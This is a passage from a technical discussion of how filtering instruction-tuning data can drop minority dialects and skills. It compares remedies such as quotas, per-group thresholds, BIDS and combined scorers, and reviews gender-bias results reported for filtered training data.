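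A quota can also keep a group's examples in the dataset without preserving what makes them distinctive. If a reward model scores a dialect low and still selects the examples that fill the dialect's quota, it will tend to pick those closest to mainstream English. Choosing at random among the group's acceptable examples would avoid this, as would using a scorer trained on the preferences of the dialect's speakers.

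A separate threshold for each group gives the same result as a quota if both keep the same share of each group. The alternative is to set thresholds by quality, so that examples just above the threshold are equally good in every group. This avoids accepting bad examples to fill a quota, but it requires reliable human judgements for every group and doesn't guarantee that enough examples will remain.

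BIDS applies a similar idea to skills. It takes a few examples of each skill as targets and puts the influence scores for each target on a common scale, so that targets with larger raw scores don't dominate. It then repeatedly adds the example whose influence on any one target most exceeds the selected subset's average for that target. After one epoch of training on 15% of the pool, models averaged 46.1 with BIDS, 45.7 with random selection and 45.2 with LESS's own rule. The gain is small, and the method can protect only the skills included among the targets.

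Combining scorers doesn't require a list of groups or skills. The Shanghai team averaged each example's percentile rank on DEITA's quality score, which they say favours long, well-formatted answers, and on IFD, which they say favours answers that depend logically on the request. The combination scored 98.7 overall on their rescaled measure. On GSM8K it scored 66.7, compared with 62.6 for IFD alone, the next best. This is promising for mathematics, but the team compared the scorers with full data and apparently not with a random subset. Averaging also won't help if both scorers undervalue the same examples.

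To protect minority judgements, researchers could collect labels from several groups of annotators, train a scorer on each group's labels, and reserve part of the filtered dataset for the examples each scorer rates highest. This appears to be untested for instruction data, and it would be expensive because each group would need a panel like the one behind CaR. The groups would also need to differ in what they want from an answer, and recruiting another seven computer science students might not provide that difference.

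Reading a sample of the rejected examples takes less work. Gururangan and colleagues recommend looking more closely at what a filter excludes. One person could review 200 rejected examples in about four days at the pace of the experts who revised Alpaca, who also had to rewrite every faulty pair. But in the made-up pool, a random 200 of the 9,000 rejected examples would include only about 11 from the group. Reviewers should therefore sample separately from the groups and skills they are worried about, particularly from examples just below the cut-off.

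The simplest remedy is to filter less. Keeping 10% of the made-up pool instead of 2% leaves 20 of the group's examples instead of 3, and nobody has to identify the group. It would also help with losses caused by too little data, which may include those on MMLU and VizWiz. Filtering less means more training, but for small models this often costs less than the labels that the other remedies need.

### Filtering to reduce bias

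Filtering can also remove prejudiced or abusive examples, so less filtering isn't always fairer. Aponte, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Fine-Tuning LLMs using Heterogeneous Feedback*, combined a set of language puzzles with conversations that had toxicity ratings. They ranked the conversation prompts by how much the answers to each differed in toxicity, kept the top fraction of each topic cluster, and trained LLaMA 7B on the result. They then measured gender bias in three ways, all based on how the model's predictions change when a sentence goes against a stereotype. Lower is better:

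| Model | Predicted word | Whole phrase | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.459 | 3.039 | 0.001 |
| Instruction tuning, 60% of the data | 0.795 | 7.556 | 0.041 |
| Instruction tuning, all the data | 0.412 | 3.885 | 0.033 |
| With reinforcement learning, 60% of the data | 0.473 | 2.947 | 0.001 |
| With reinforcement learning, all the data | 0.363 | 3.157 | 0.007 |

After reinforcement learning, the filtered data produced less bias than the unfiltered data on two of the three measures and more on the third. Aponte's team conclude that filtering can both improve quality and reduce bias. After instruction tuning alone, the relevant stage here, the unfiltered data produced less bias on all three measures, also when compared with subsets of 20% and 40%. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered subset can produce less bias on some measures after further training, but not that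 filtering instruction data reduces bias.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies in which filters disproportionately flagged text by or about minority groups as harmful. A toxicity filter could therefore remove a group's ordinary speech along with insults aimed at the group, and a test of gender stereotypes would detect only the effect of removing the insults.
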